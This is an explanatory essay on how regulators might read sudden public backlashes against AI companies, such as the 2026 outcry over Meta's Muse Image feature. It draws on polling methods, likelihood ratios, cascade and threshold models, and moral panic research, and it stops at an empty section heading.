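# Sudden public reactions to AI companies as signals for governance

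## What a sudden public reaction is and what it could tell a regulator

A sudden public reaction to an AI company is a large change, within days or a few months, in what people say or do about that company or about AI in general. Meta, which owns Instagram, faced one after it launched an image generator, Muse Image, inside its chatbot on 7 July 2026. One feature let users name a public Instagram account and generate pictures from its photos. Meta had switched the feature on by default for public accounts, as the Identity Theft Resource Center explained in *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026), so anyone who knew a username could generate images of that person's face, and Meta would not notify that person. Complaints spread for three days. On 10 July Meta added a note to its launch announcement, *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), saying that the feature had "missed the mark" and was no longer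 available.

Officials who oversee AI companies usually know less about the products than the companies do, and a wave of complaints can reach them before any audit or inspection. But the complaints may concern a trivial fault or target the wrong company. Muse Image was an easy case because anyone could find the fault in a settings menu, and the company removed it within the week. Most cases are harder, and officials have to decide how much to infer from the anger itself.

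Reactions take several forms, often at once. The Straits Times reported in *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026) that the actor Hannah Einbinder told Instagram users to turn the setting off, and that on 9 July SAG-AFTRA, the American union of actors and other media workers, urged members and other users to opt out. The independent Australian member of parliament Allegra Spender also opted out and spoke against the tool, as AdNews noted in *Meta muzzles Muse* (2026). Other reactions are boycotts, like the QuitGPT campaign to delete ChatGPT that Caswell described in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (2026), or local protests. Cancellations of data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI companies run on, reached a record in the first quarter of 2026 amid resistance from nearby communities, according to figures that Axios cited in *An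 AI hate wave is here* (2026). Some reactions appear first in polls, as the swing in opinion on AI in September and October 2026 did.

These forms count different people. A poll includes people who are indifferent, while a boycott or a protest includes only those who act, and a press storm depends on what editors think will interest readers. *What Does the Public Think About AI* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns against inferring one kind of reaction from another. A person who supports some use of AI may not intend to use it, and disapproval does not reveal whether someone will change their daily or political behaviour. In the 189 opinion studies that the review covered, 88% of questions were about what people know or judge about AI, only 7% were about behaviour and 4% were about feelings.

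A poll can represent a whole population only if its participants are chosen at random, because people who sign themselves up differ from people who don't. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) cites a poll of volunteers in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when the Pew Research Center put the question to a randomly recruited panel. Even a random sample differs from the population by chance, and the margin of error is the range within which that difference usually falls. *October Poll Finds Economy and Living Costs Nearly Tied for U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that 85% of 1,119 Americans cited the economy and 84% cited living costs, but the margin of error was 3.9 points, so the one-point gap was not evidence of a real difference.

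Many polls on AI fail the test of random sampling. Of 112 AI surveys whose samples Dreksler and colleagues compared, 18% used random ones.

Public hostility is also different from a sudden reaction. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one. The ratio was about two to one in 2021. That is a large change, though Pew altered its introduction to the question in between, and it took nearly five years. A sudden reaction is a jump on top of such a trend, and the clearest way to detect one is to ask the same poll question before and after.

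### Belief, salience and expression

If angry posts about an AI company triple in a week, people may have come to believe something new about it, or they may care more about what they already believed. They may also think and care as they did before but be more willing to say so. A regulator cannot tell which from the number of posts alone.

Most polls try to measure belief, and their results depend on the question. Roser compared five American surveys from 2026 and found more people negative about AI than positive in every one, but the size of the gap varied a great deal. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% took it. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% said harm and 34% said good. Comparing the positive shares from Quinnipiac in March (34%) and Pew in June (9%) would suggest a steep fall in three months, but the two polls used different questions.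 The margin of error doesn't account for this difference because it covers only sampling error. Gallup (2026) lists question wording and practical difficulties as further sources of error in its own surveys.

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Good Authority (2024), a political science site for general readers, points out that because attention is limited, a hot summer or a flood can push crime down people's list of worries even when crime hasn't changed. After a gunman killed children at a school in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022, 55% of American voters rated gun policy extremely important to their vote. Four months later, Gallup (2022) found that the figure had fallen 17 points, while no other issue had moved by a statistically meaningful amount. Congress had passed a gun law in June, which may have satisfied some voters, but a fall that fast is weak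 evidence of how dangerous guns were in June or in October.

A large part of the public holds an unfavourable view of AI that it seldom thinks about. For its *Most Important Problem* series, Gallup asks Americans each month to name the country's most important problem in their own words. From March to September 2026, no more than 1% in any month gave an answer that fell under "advancement of computers/technology", while 30% named the government or poor leadership in September. Some people who fear that AI will take their jobs may have said "unemployment" instead, but only 1% gave that answer. Just before the November midterm elections, EconoTimes's *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported one survey that put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, and another in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community. One vivid event can bring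 that unfavourable view to mind for many people at once, and their reaction would look like a judgement of the event even if hardly anyone had learned anything from it.

*Distinguishing between most important problems and issues* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) compared answers about the most important "problem" with answers about the most important "issue" and found them very similar. Both mostly reflected how bad people thought a problem was. A jump in Gallup's series could therefore mean that people care more or that they think things have got worse, and the series alone does not show which.

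Expression is what people are willing to say. Good Authority notes that even in a survey, some respondents may name the problem they think others care about. That pressure is greater in public. An Instagram user who had long disliked how Meta handles photos could say so more easily after a well-known actor and a union had said it first, while a user who enjoyed the new feature had a reason to keep quiet. The posts from that week can't show how many users of each kind there were. This matters most to a regulator when the reaction is loud but the polls are flat, because the most likely change is then in who feels free to speak, and the worry or hostility may be years old.

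### Four questions for a regulator

A reaction could help a regulator judge whether there is a problem, how big it is, who is responsible, and what should be done. Muse Image shows how much more useful the same reaction can be for some of these questions than for others.

The public was right that there was a problem. Users could see that Meta had opted them in and that strangers could make pictures of them, and they needed no expertise to object. The main reason to take sudden reactions seriously is that people who use a product often notice a fault before anyone with a duty to look for it.

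The reaction did not show how large the problem was. To judge that, a regulator would need to know how many people had used the feature, what share of the pictures did harm, and how much of that harm would have happened anyway. The law firm CMS, in *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026), judged the technology "not particularly novel" because advanced models could already produce highly realistic images. Angry users could not see any of the quantities a regulator would need, and they might have been just as angry if only ten people had tried the feature.

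Responsibility was clear in this case because Meta built the tool, ran the platform and chose the default. Often, though, several firms contribute to a product. If a small company builds a companion app on a large company's model and the app gives a teenager dangerous advice, the fault may lie in the model, the app's instructions to it, or the lack of an age check. The public has not seen the records that would show which, and people will tend to blame the company they know.

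People who agreed about the problem asked for different remedies. Einbinder wanted users to switch the feature off. SAG-AFTRA called anything short of "a clear and conspicuous opt-in" unacceptable. An opt-in would have kept the feature for those who chose it, but SAG-AFTRA then welcomed Meta's decision to remove it altogether. There was also some confusion about what the offence had been. CMS said the concern was about training an image generator on people's posts, whereas Meta described in its note a tool that drew on an account when a user named it. Removing that tool stops strangers from naming accounts but doesn't affect which photos a company trains its models on. A regulator who assumed the matter was settled when the outcry ended would have missed this.

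### False alarms, misses and the likelihood ratio

How far an outburst should change a regulator's mind depends on how much more often outbursts follow serious problems than minor ones. The likelihood ratio measures this, and it accounts for both false alarms (strong reactions to small risks) and misses (weak reactions to large ones).

likelihood ratio = (share of serious failures that outrage follows) ÷ (share of minor failures that outrage follows)

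In an invented example, outrage follows 80% of serious failures and 40% of minor ones, a ratio of 2. Before any outrage, the regulator thinks a newly reported failure has a 10% chance of being serious, or odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, multiplies those odds by the ratio. The odds become 2 to 9, so outrage raises the probability only to about 18%.

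Counting cases makes the result less surprising. Out of 1,000 failures, 100 are serious and 900 minor.

| | All failures | Outrage, if it follows 40% of minor failures | Outrage, if it follows 5% of minor failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Minor | 900 | 360 | 45 |
| Chance that a failure is serious | 10% | 80 in 440, about 18% | 80 in 125, 64% |

Suppose outrage follows 80% of serious failures and 40% of minor ones. A regulator who treated it as proof of a serious failure would be wrong more than four times in five, because minor failures are so much more common that they cause most of the outrage. If outrage followed only 5% of minor failures, the ratio of the two rates would rise to 16, the odds that the failure was serious to 16 to 9, and the probability to 64%. The whole gain comes from the public reacting to fewer minor failures, since it still reacts to the same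 share of serious ones.

The absence of outrage is also evidence. In the 40% case, 560 failures pass without outrage and 20 of them are serious, so a week without outrage lowers the chance that a failure is serious from 10% to a little under 4%. That is reassuring about any one failure but less so about all 560 together, because a regulator who investigates only in response to outrage will never get to the 20 serious ones.

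Whether 18% is high enough depends on what the regulator plans to do. Suppose an inquiry costs 1 unit and saves 8 if the failure turns out to be serious. The inquiry is then worthwhile if the chance of a serious failure is above 1/8, or 12.5%. The original 10% was too low, but an outburst with a ratio of only 2 raises the chance enough to justify an inquiry. An order to withdraw the product might cost 5 units for the same saving, so the chance would have to be above 5/8, or 62.5%. Only the outburst with few false alarms raises the chance above that, and only slightly.

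The ratio also depends on the question, so the same reaction can have a high ratio for one question and an uninformative one for another. Suppose the public blames the best-known company in 80% of the cases where that company is at fault, and in 80% of the cases where its supplier is. The ratio for blame is then 1, and the public's blame does not change the regulator's estimate of who is at fault, however many people join in. The same reaction might have a ratio of 16 on whether anything serious has gone wrong. Similarly, if people are as angry about a fault that affects ten users as about one that affects ten million, their anger does not help the regulator estimate how many users were affected.

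Real regulators do not have figures like the 80% and the 40%. To estimate them, someone would have to list failures without regard to publicity, grade each one by its harm, and only then check which had caused an outcry. A list compiled from news reports would not work because it would leave out most of the failures, serious and minor, that caused no outcry.

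## Theories of how opinion can swing without new facts

An outcry is weaker evidence of a failure when people join it by repeating a claim than when they each find the fault themselves. If one user finds a fault in a product and 999 others repeat the claim, an official has only one observation of the fault, but the posts may look much the same as if all thousand users had found it.

Anyone could check the complaint about Muse Image in a settings menu, but most people can't check whether a chatbot company keeps private conversations or whether its next model could help someone make a weapon, so they go by what others seem to think. Economists, sociologists and legal scholars have described several ways opinion on such questions can swing sharply with very little new information.

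### How a fear can grow through its own publicity

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, use the term "availability cascade" for a self-reinforcing process in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people repeat it in public.

A cascade generally starts with an event that catches public attention, such as a chemical leak. People then judge how likely such events are by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. This is often sensible for someone with no time to study a risk, but it misleads when the examples people remember are not the common ones. According to research that Kuran and Sunstein cite, people greatly overestimate deaths from accidents and electrocution, which the media cover heavily, and underestimate deaths from heart disease, strokes and asthma.

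Psychologists usually study the heuristic in laboratories, where each person answers alone. Outside the laboratory, public discussion shapes what people think, because the examples that come to mind depend on what others are talking about. Each person who voices a fear makes the example behind it easier for the next person to recall, and if that person speaks up too, it becomes easier still.

Part of a swing in opinion can come from an informational cascade, in which people adopt a belief because others appear to hold it. In Kuran and Sunstein's illustration, Ames seems to believe that an abandoned waste dump is dangerous. Barr has serious doubts but gives way because Ames seems sure. Cotton would have laughed at the idea, but starts to take it seriously because he knows two people who believe it. Douglas and Entin then accept it because all their friends do, so five people end up believing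 it although at most one of them had any evidence.

Opinion can swing without new facts only if most people know little about the matter themselves and differ in how easily others persuade them. If everyone reacted to the same news at the same moment, opinion would shift just as far, but each person would have judged independently. People also give some voices more weight than others. When a chemical manufacturers' association releases data showing that a site is safe, listeners may discount the data because the association has so much at stake, and some may suspect a cover-up and worry more. An AI company that publishes reassuring tests of its own product could meet the same distrust.

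The rest of the growth comes from a reputational cascade, in which people express a belief to win approval or avoid blame, whatever they privately think. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a waste spill after which ambitious journalists, and politicians who want to look green, denounce the company. The first people to notice join in to look virtuous. As the criticism gets louder, more people notice and some join for the same reason. Doubters have a further motive to keep quiet, because questioning the alarm takes a long justification and sharing it does not. Even an official who thinks the spill is harmless may express concern to avoid being called weak on the environment if opinion turns.

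The two kinds of cascade reinforce each other. Suppose that two neighbours say a site is contaminated, and a third, who doubts it, agrees with them so as not to seem callous. A fourth neighbour then counts three believers and becomes frightened. Her fear is sincere, although it rests partly on the third neighbour's insincere agreement. The remaining sceptics hear fewer people share their doubts and may begin to wonder whether they have missed something obvious. An official who interviewed the neighbours late in the process would find that many sincerely believed the site was contaminated, but would learn little from their sincerity about how the belief arose.

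#### People who set out to start a cascade

Some people try to start availability cascades on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein call these people availability entrepreneurs. They may work in government, the media, charities or companies, for selfish or unselfish ends. For example, businesses that want to limit lawsuits publicise the few cases in which juries awarded enormous damages. An AI company would be using the same method if it publicised one patient whose cancer its software caught, and so would a campaigner who publicised one patient whose cancer the software missed.

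Kuran and Sunstein think that many of these people, perhaps most, believe what they say. One of their examples is the false claim, common in the American press each December, that suicides rise over the holidays. It comes partly from well-meaning suicide hotlines, which raise much of their money at the end of the tax year. Publicity about suicide can lead to more deaths, but Kuran and Sunstein allow that the donations may prevent more deaths than the publicity causes.

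Journalists and politicians help a cascade spread. Media outlets want larger audiences and tend to stress danger over safety. Their commentators may seem to disagree while differing only on details. Reporters also rely on press releases more than readers realise. As a test, journalism students at the University of Tennessee wrote a fake announcement, supposedly issued by campaigners against "political correctness", and sent it to a large number of papers. Most ignored it, but many ran the story without checking it, and one added made-up details.

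An interest group often supplies information to members of Congress, who hold hearings at which the group testifies. Journalists cover the hearings, and citizens write to their representatives. A regulator might then hear the same claim from a newspaper, a senator and several hundred members of the public, all of whom got it, directly or indirectly, from one press release.

The same facts can lead to very different beliefs, depending on who speaks first and who hears them. Kuran and Sunstein point to nuclear power, which the French widely accept and many Americans fear, although the two countries are economically and culturally similar. Opinion within one country can also shift suddenly without any major change in the scientific evidence.

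#### Cascades that do good

Kuran and Sunstein do not treat cascades as harmful in themselves. Availability campaigns, they write, "often produce social benefits by overcoming public torpor", because they start debates about old problems that people rarely mention. One example is second-hand smoke. If people regard anyone who complains about it as prissy, those who mind have a reason to put up with it, and none of them can change the custom alone. A campaign can make complaining normal. Likewise, if global warming is serious but people treat those who warn of it as fanatics, many who agree with the warnings will keep quiet until someone makes it safer to speak.

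Cascades can lead people to overlook dangers as well as exaggerate them. If early reports suggest that a spill is minor, anyone who raises the alarm looks foolish, so others stay quiet, and a serious danger can go unnoticed for years. Kuran and Sunstein think errors of this kind can account for large numbers of premature deaths.

Their evidence does not show how often cascades go wrong. They chose their detailed cases, including the chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State and the apple chemical Alar, to illustrate harm, and they think the public overreacted in each. They admit in a footnote that opening with such vivid stories exploits the reader's availability heuristic.

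The theory is also much easier to apply to the past than to the future. Kuran and Sunstein concede that accidents too small to identify may determine whether a cascade starts. They propose ways to shield officials from public pressure, but a regulator facing an outcry cannot conclude that the public is wrong merely because the outcry is spreading as a cascade.

### How much a copying crowd knows

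An economic model gives regulators reason to treat the number of people who agree as a poor guide to how much those people know. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) assumes that everyone is rational and that nobody cares about fitting in. In the model, an informational cascade begins when a person does best to follow people who acted earlier, whatever their own information suggests.

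People decide one after another whether to adopt something, and the right answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Each person has a private signal, a piece of evidence that only they can see and that is right more often than not. They also see earlier people's choices, but not the evidence behind them.

Suppose users decide one after another whether a chatbot app is unsafe. Each has tried it briefly and formed an impression that has a 70% chance of being right. When the evidence is evenly balanced, they follow their own impression.

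The first user has only her own impression to go on, so she follows it. If the second user's impression agrees with her choice, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the evidence is balanced and he follows his own impression. Either way, his choice reveals his impression.

If the first two users both chose "unsafe", the third knows that both had a bad impression. Even if her own was good, the evidence is two to one against it, so she chooses "unsafe" as well. The fourth user realises that she would have chosen "unsafe" regardless, so he learns nothing from her choice. He faces the same two bad impressions and also chooses "unsafe", as does everyone after him. If the first two users had disagreed, their impressions would have cancelled out and the third user would have been in the position of the first. A cascade therefore starts as soon as one side leads by two choices.

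If the app really is unsafe, the first two users can go one of three ways.

| First two impressions | Chance | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | Everyone after them chooses correctly |
| Both wrong | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | Everyone after them chooses wrongly |
| One right, one wrong | 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 | The next two users start afresh |

Users can start over several times, but the chance that no cascade has begun after ten users is only about 1%. The chance that the cascade is wrong is the share of wrong starts among all starts that lead to a cascade, which is 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%. This chance is the same whether a hundred people follow or a million.

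A hundred people who decided without seeing one another's choices would do far better than the copying crowd. If each is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is wrong only about once in 100,000 tries. Both crowds start with the same amount of evidence, but the copying crowd uses the impressions of fewer than four people on average. It is right 84% of the time, about as often as a majority of five independent people would be.

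The exact chance of a wrong cascade depends on what undecided people do. In the model by Bikhchandani and colleagues, undecided people toss a coin, so the second person sometimes copies the first against his own evidence. Under that rule, their formula gives a wrong cascade about 25% of the time.

The crowd ends up unanimous that the app is unsafe about 84% of the time when it is unsafe and about 16% of the time when it is safe. The likelihood ratio is 0.49/0.09, or 5.4, the same as for two independent users who agree with each other. A regulator who had put the chance of a serious fault at 10% should therefore raise it to about 38%, whether the report comes from a million unanimous users or from those two.

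If 100 users had judged independently and split 60 to 40 in favour of "unsafe", the ratio would have been more than 20 million. A modest majority among people who judged independently can therefore be much better evidence than unanimity among people who watched one another.

#### Early voices and new evidence

The first person to speak can have more influence than everyone who follows. Suppose the first user's impressions are right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. The second user, knowing this, defers to her even when his own impression disagrees, and a cascade begins at once. The whole crowd is then right only 71% of the time, compared with 84% if the first user is no better informed than the rest. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that it can be better for the best-informed person to speak late, because a late expert can break a cascade that has gone wrong, as a security researcher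 could by examining the app's code after a month of complaints.

A cascade of this kind is fragile, however many people have joined. Suppose a regulator publishes one test of the app, as reliable as a single user's impression, and the result is "safe". The lead of bad impressions over good ones falls from two to one, so the next user with a good impression is undecided and follows that impression. People start to use their own evidence again. If undecided users toss a coin instead, a slightly weaker test can be enough, because some cascades then rest on one person's evidence.

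Repeated releases of public information make a correct cascade even more likely. When Bikhchandani and colleagues set the accuracy of private signals at 75%, the thousandth person had an 81% chance of being in a correct cascade with no public information. That chance rose to 86% with an average of one public signal per thousand people, and to 98% with an average of ten.

Weak public information can do harm if it is released before anyone has decided. Early users rely on it, so their choices reveal less about what they saw for themselves, and some later users end up worse off. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of oat bran, which became popular after early reports that it lowered cholesterol, fell out of favour when a new study contradicted them, and then did moderately well in a further study. Once a cascade has begun, choices no longer reveal anything, and in the model everyone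 then gains from public information.

The model leaves out some things that make real crowds better informed. Its users see only what others chose, whereas people who complain online often explain why and attach a recording or a screenshot, although a thousand posts sharing the same screenshot still contain only one piece of evidence. When everyone can see the evidence behind earlier choices, enough contrary evidence will eventually change the crowd's opinion. The model also limits users to a yes-or-no choice. Bikhchandani and colleagues note a result by the economist Lee that behaviour generally converges on the right answer when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, because small differences in what they do reveal differences in what they know. The arithmetic therefore applies best to bare signs of agreement, such as reposts, petition signatures and deleted accounts.

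### Discontent that people hide

In the cascade model, people's knowledge is lost because their choices stop revealing it, not because they hide it. Social pressure may also lead people to deliberately state a view in public that differs from their private one, which Kuran calls preference falsification. This can keep a widely shared complaint hidden until a small event brings it into the open.

The sociologist Granovetter, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must do something before that person will do it too. In a riot, for example, the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows. A radical may join after seeing very few others do so, while a cautious person may wait until nearly everyone has joined.

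Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

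If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody else is willing to join a riot of one. The average threshold rises from 49.5 to 49.51, and the number of rioters drops from 100 to 1.

Granovetter wrote the general rule as r(t+1) = F(r(t)), where r(t) is the share of people who have joined by step t and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower.

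r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The process stops when the share who have joined equals the share willing to join at that level, or F(r) = r. In the changed crowd, it stops at one person because only one person has a threshold of 1 or lower.

The two crowds are almost identical, but Granovetter suggested that newspapers would describe the first as radicals and the second as solid citizens looking on as a lone troublemaker broke a window. He concluded that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

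The same example shows how a minor event can set off a large reaction. Suppose a stranger breaks another window in the second square. Two people are now rioting, so the two people whose threshold is 2 join in. With four people rioting, those with thresholds 3 and 4 join too, and before long the whole crowd is rioting. The stranger changed nobody's opinion, though an observer who compared the scene before and after might say that he had turned 99 peaceful people into rioters, or that they were rioting about a window.

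#### Why people wait

Granovetter took thresholds as given and worked out what follows from them. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) asked where thresholds come from, using political revolution as his case. Each person in his model has a private view of the government and must choose which side to support in public.

value of a public position = reputation gained by taking it + satisfaction of being honest

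The more people already support a side, the more reputation a person gains by supporting it. People also get more satisfaction from being honest the closer their public position is to their private one. A person who dislikes the government will still support it in public while the opposition looks weak, and will switch when the opposition seems large enough. Those who dislike the government most will switch first.

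In two of Kuran's examples, nobody publicly opposes the government. In the first, if something convinced people that the opposition had more than 20% of society behind it, counting influential people more heavily, supporters would keep switching until it had everyone. If people thought it had less, the opposition would fade away. In the second, the tipping point is 50% and the opposition would end up with 80%. Kuran measured the danger to a government by taking the size of the final shift and subtracting the jump in perceived support needed to set it off, which gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 in the first society and 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 in the second. An outsider who counted public opponents could not tell the two societies apart.

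Private anger can keep growing without changing what people say in public. In another of Kuran's examples, 20% of the population want the government gone as strongly as possible, but nobody speaks out because each would be speaking alone. Kuran therefore denies that discontent leads automatically to protest. He cites Snyder and Tilly, who found that the amount of collective violence in France between 1830 and 1960 did not correlate with how discontented people were.

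Real revolutions have surprised even people who were well placed to foresee them. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, and 16 months later he fled the country. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the movement against him, told close associates that the Shah would probably survive. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied the same theory to the fall of communism. He argued that East Europeans had hidden their hostility to their governments so well that they misled one another about the chance of a successful uprising. Once people feel free to describe their old grievances, historians can easily argue that the revolution was bound to happen.

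The model also implies that a movement's public support can come to exceed its private support. As support grows, so does the reward for joining, and eventually people join who privately disagree. Many of the Shah's supporters went over to Khomeini as his victory began to seem likely. So an outcry may understate how many people share a complaint in the first days and overstate it at its height. Kuran later set out the general theory, which covers much more than revolutions, in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995).

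Criticising an AI company can be risky, though not dangerous in the way that criticising the Shah was. An employee whose firm has just bought an AI system may not want to seem backward, and an artist whose clients like AI images may not want to lose them. If such people have kept quiet for years, one unpopular product launch could bring out complaints that have little to do with that product. The suddenness would not show whether their discontent was new or old, shallow or deep, because thresholds work in the same way when nobody has a grievance. Granovetter applied his model to rumours, and to people at a boring lecture who are waiting for someone else to leave first.

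Kuran's theory is hard to test because it assumes that people hide their private views until the event. After a revolution, people also have a motive to say they had always opposed the old regime. Researchers can at least check whether the mechanism works as described by simulating it. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) used computer simulations of Kuran's model, in which many individuals react to one another, to find out what makes a sudden collapse more or less likely. Such simulations can show how sudden collapses could be possible yet rare, but not that any particular revolution or outcry happened that way.

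### Telling the processes apart

An official facing a sudden outcry wants to know whether people found a fault for themselves, copied one another, gave in to pressure, or finally said what they had long thought. The theories imply that each of these causes would leave different evidence, though real outcries will often have more than one.

| What happened | Where the claims come from | Anonymous answers and public statements | After the coverage ends |
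|---|---|---|---|
| Many people found the fault | Many unconnected users, some of them before the coverage | The two agree | Complaints continue until someone fixes the fault |
| People copied a belief | A few sources that most posts repeat | The two agree, since people believe what they repeat | Belief may collapse when good contrary evidence appears |
| People gave in to pressure | Often a few prominent critics | Anonymous answers are milder | Public criticism fades as the pressure does |
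| People voiced an old grievance | Many users, with complaints going back years | Anonymous answers were hostile before the outcry began | Complaints continue, perhaps about other products |

When checking the source of the claims, an official should count separate origins and ignore the number of posts. Dates help, because a person who complained before the first news report cannot have copied it. If three users as reliable as those in the cascade example independently reported the same fault, the likelihood ratio would be about 12.7, more than twice the ratio for the unanimous million in that example.

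This assumes the official would also have heard from users who looked for the fault and did not find it. Complaint lines do not record those users, so three complaints about an app with ten million users are much weaker evidence than three bad results from a random sample of three. The official could correct for this by contacting a small random sample of users.

Kuran and Sunstein recommend polls that guarantee anonymity to learn whether people are bowing to social pressure, because respondents can give unpopular answers without fear of retaliation. Anonymity does not correct honest mistakes, since a person who has picked up a false belief from her friends will sincerely repeat it to a pollster. A gap between private and public answers is therefore evidence of social pressure, but the public can be wrong even when there is no gap.

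The level of distrust in anonymous answers matters as well as any change in it. Suppose public criticism of a company triples while the share of people who say anonymously that they distrust it stays the same. If that share was 70%, the new critics have probably stopped hiding their views. If it was 20%, many of them may be saying what they think others want to hear.

The persistence of an alarm is harder to interpret, because a mistaken alarm may last for years even though, in the model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, beliefs that rest on copying give way easily to new information. Americans still ranked hazardous waste sites first among environmental problems in 1987, years after the alarm over Love Canal, although follow-up studies had found no abnormal health trends among the people who lived there. New laws and frequent mentions by politicians can keep an example in people's minds long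 after the evidence has changed.

How opinion responds to good new evidence is more informative than how it changes with time alone, provided the evidence comes from someone the public trusts. If an independent laboratory tests the chatbot app and finds no fault, and anonymous opinion swings back within weeks, the original belief probably rested on little evidence. If opinion does not move, people may have strong evidence from their own use of the app, or they may not trust the laboratory. If anonymous opinion swings back while public criticism continues, people are probably still afraid to be the first to say that the app seems safe.

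## Moral panic research and its test on ChatGPT

Theories of cascades explain how alarm can spread on little evidence, but not whether it is out of proportion to the threat. Sociologists use the term "moral panic" for a short period of concern and hostility towards a group or thing that is disproportionate to the threat. Politicians and columnists also use the term, often to dismiss a worry. An official who hears an outcry over an AI company called a moral panic therefore needs to know what conditions it must meet to count as one.

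### From seaside fights to five criteria

*Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (Cohen, 1972) examines how Britain reacted to the mods and the rockers, two youth groups that fought each other at seaside resorts in 1964. In Cohen's account, a moral panic begins when a group or event comes to look like a threat to society's values. Newspapers stereotype it; editors, bishops and politicians denounce it; and experts offer diagnoses and remedies. The alarm then dies down, though it sometimes leads to new laws. Cohen called the people blamed "folk devils".

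In his introduction to the 2002 edition, Cohen wrote that the label "moral panic" suggests that a threat has been exaggerated, either compared with better evidence about it or compared with more serious problems. He added that the label does not imply that the threat is imaginary or the public deluded.

People can also be right to be horrified and still blame the wrong thing. In February 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered two-year-old James Bulger near Liverpool. The trial judge remarked that violent videos might be part of the explanation, and the press soon reported that one boy's father had rented the horror film *Child's Play 3*. The Sun newspaper staged a public burning of horror videos. Four months later a senior police officer said checks on the families' homes and rental records showed that the boys had watched neither that film nor anything like it.

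The sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned Cohen's description into five criteria in 1994:

- Concern: people worry more about the behaviour of some group.
- Hostility: they turn against the group and treat it as a folk devil.
- Consensus: they widely agree that the threat is real and serious.
- Disproportion: their concern goes beyond what a realistic appraisal of the threat would support.
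- Volatility: the reaction erupts suddenly and may subside just as fast.

Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, thinks this list leaves out a feature that mattered to Cohen, which is that people treat the event as a symptom of a wider moral decline ("it's not just this") because they fear for a way of life. People saw Bulger's murder as a sign of everything they thought was wrong with Britain, from absent fathers to television.

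Of the five criteria, disproportion best distinguishes a moral panic from a justified campaign. If a factory poisons a river, concern may rise suddenly and a whole town may agree that the owners are villains, but that would not be a moral panic, because the poison is real.

### The technology panic cycle and the advice to wait

New media and machines have often caused alarm of this kind. *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) summarises a four-stage cycle that the psychologist Amy Orben proposed in 2020. First, worries about a new technology grow as people blame it for a troubling change in society and treat its use as a moral question. Politicians respond by funding research into its effects, which Orben calls political outsourcing. Researchers then study the technology as if nobody had studied anything like it before, which she calls wheel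 reinvention. Finally, a new panic restarts the cycle.

Orben named the cycle after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must push a boulder uphill forever. She is as critical of researchers as of the public. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* quotes a passage in which she asks psychologists to consider whether their work on such panics brings "a net benefit to society and academia".

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, used a similar cycle to argue against early regulation. *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023) divides the "tech panic cycle" into four stages: trusting beginnings, rising panic, deflating fears and moving on. In this account, few people know the technology at the start, and fears are low. Campaigners, threatened industries, journalists and politicians then repeat increasingly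 extreme claims until hysteria peaks. After that, people try the technology, conclude that the critics exaggerated, and forget about it.

In May 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, Grady and Castro placed generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound on request) in the rising panic stage. They advised policymakers to hold off on any new law aimed directly at the technology until the cycle reached its last stage.

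Their evidence comes from the history of books, recorded music and film. An American newspaper blamed a 16-year-old girl's suicide on sentimental novels in 1897, and a physician in Heidelberg blamed jazz for tooth decay in 1927. Hasty rules can also do damage. After an alarm about cinema, an American code required films to uphold "Christian values", and British censors banned the gangster film *The Public Enemy*. Garland gives a worse case, Britain's scare over satanic child abuse in the early 1990s, which seems to have been wholly delusional. Some people were still in prison because of it in 2008.

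The same history gives less support for waiting. Grady and Castro concede that some past worries were legitimate and that society often adapted to reduce the risks. The American musicians' union banned its members from making records in 1942 and later lifted the ban in return for royalties, so that fear faded partly because people acted on it.

Fears also fade when people get used to a technology. According to *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, people with personal experience of a new technology are less likely to believe it corrupts the young. But familiarity is poor evidence of safety, since people were used to cigarettes before they learned how many people smoking killed.

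#### What became of the fears

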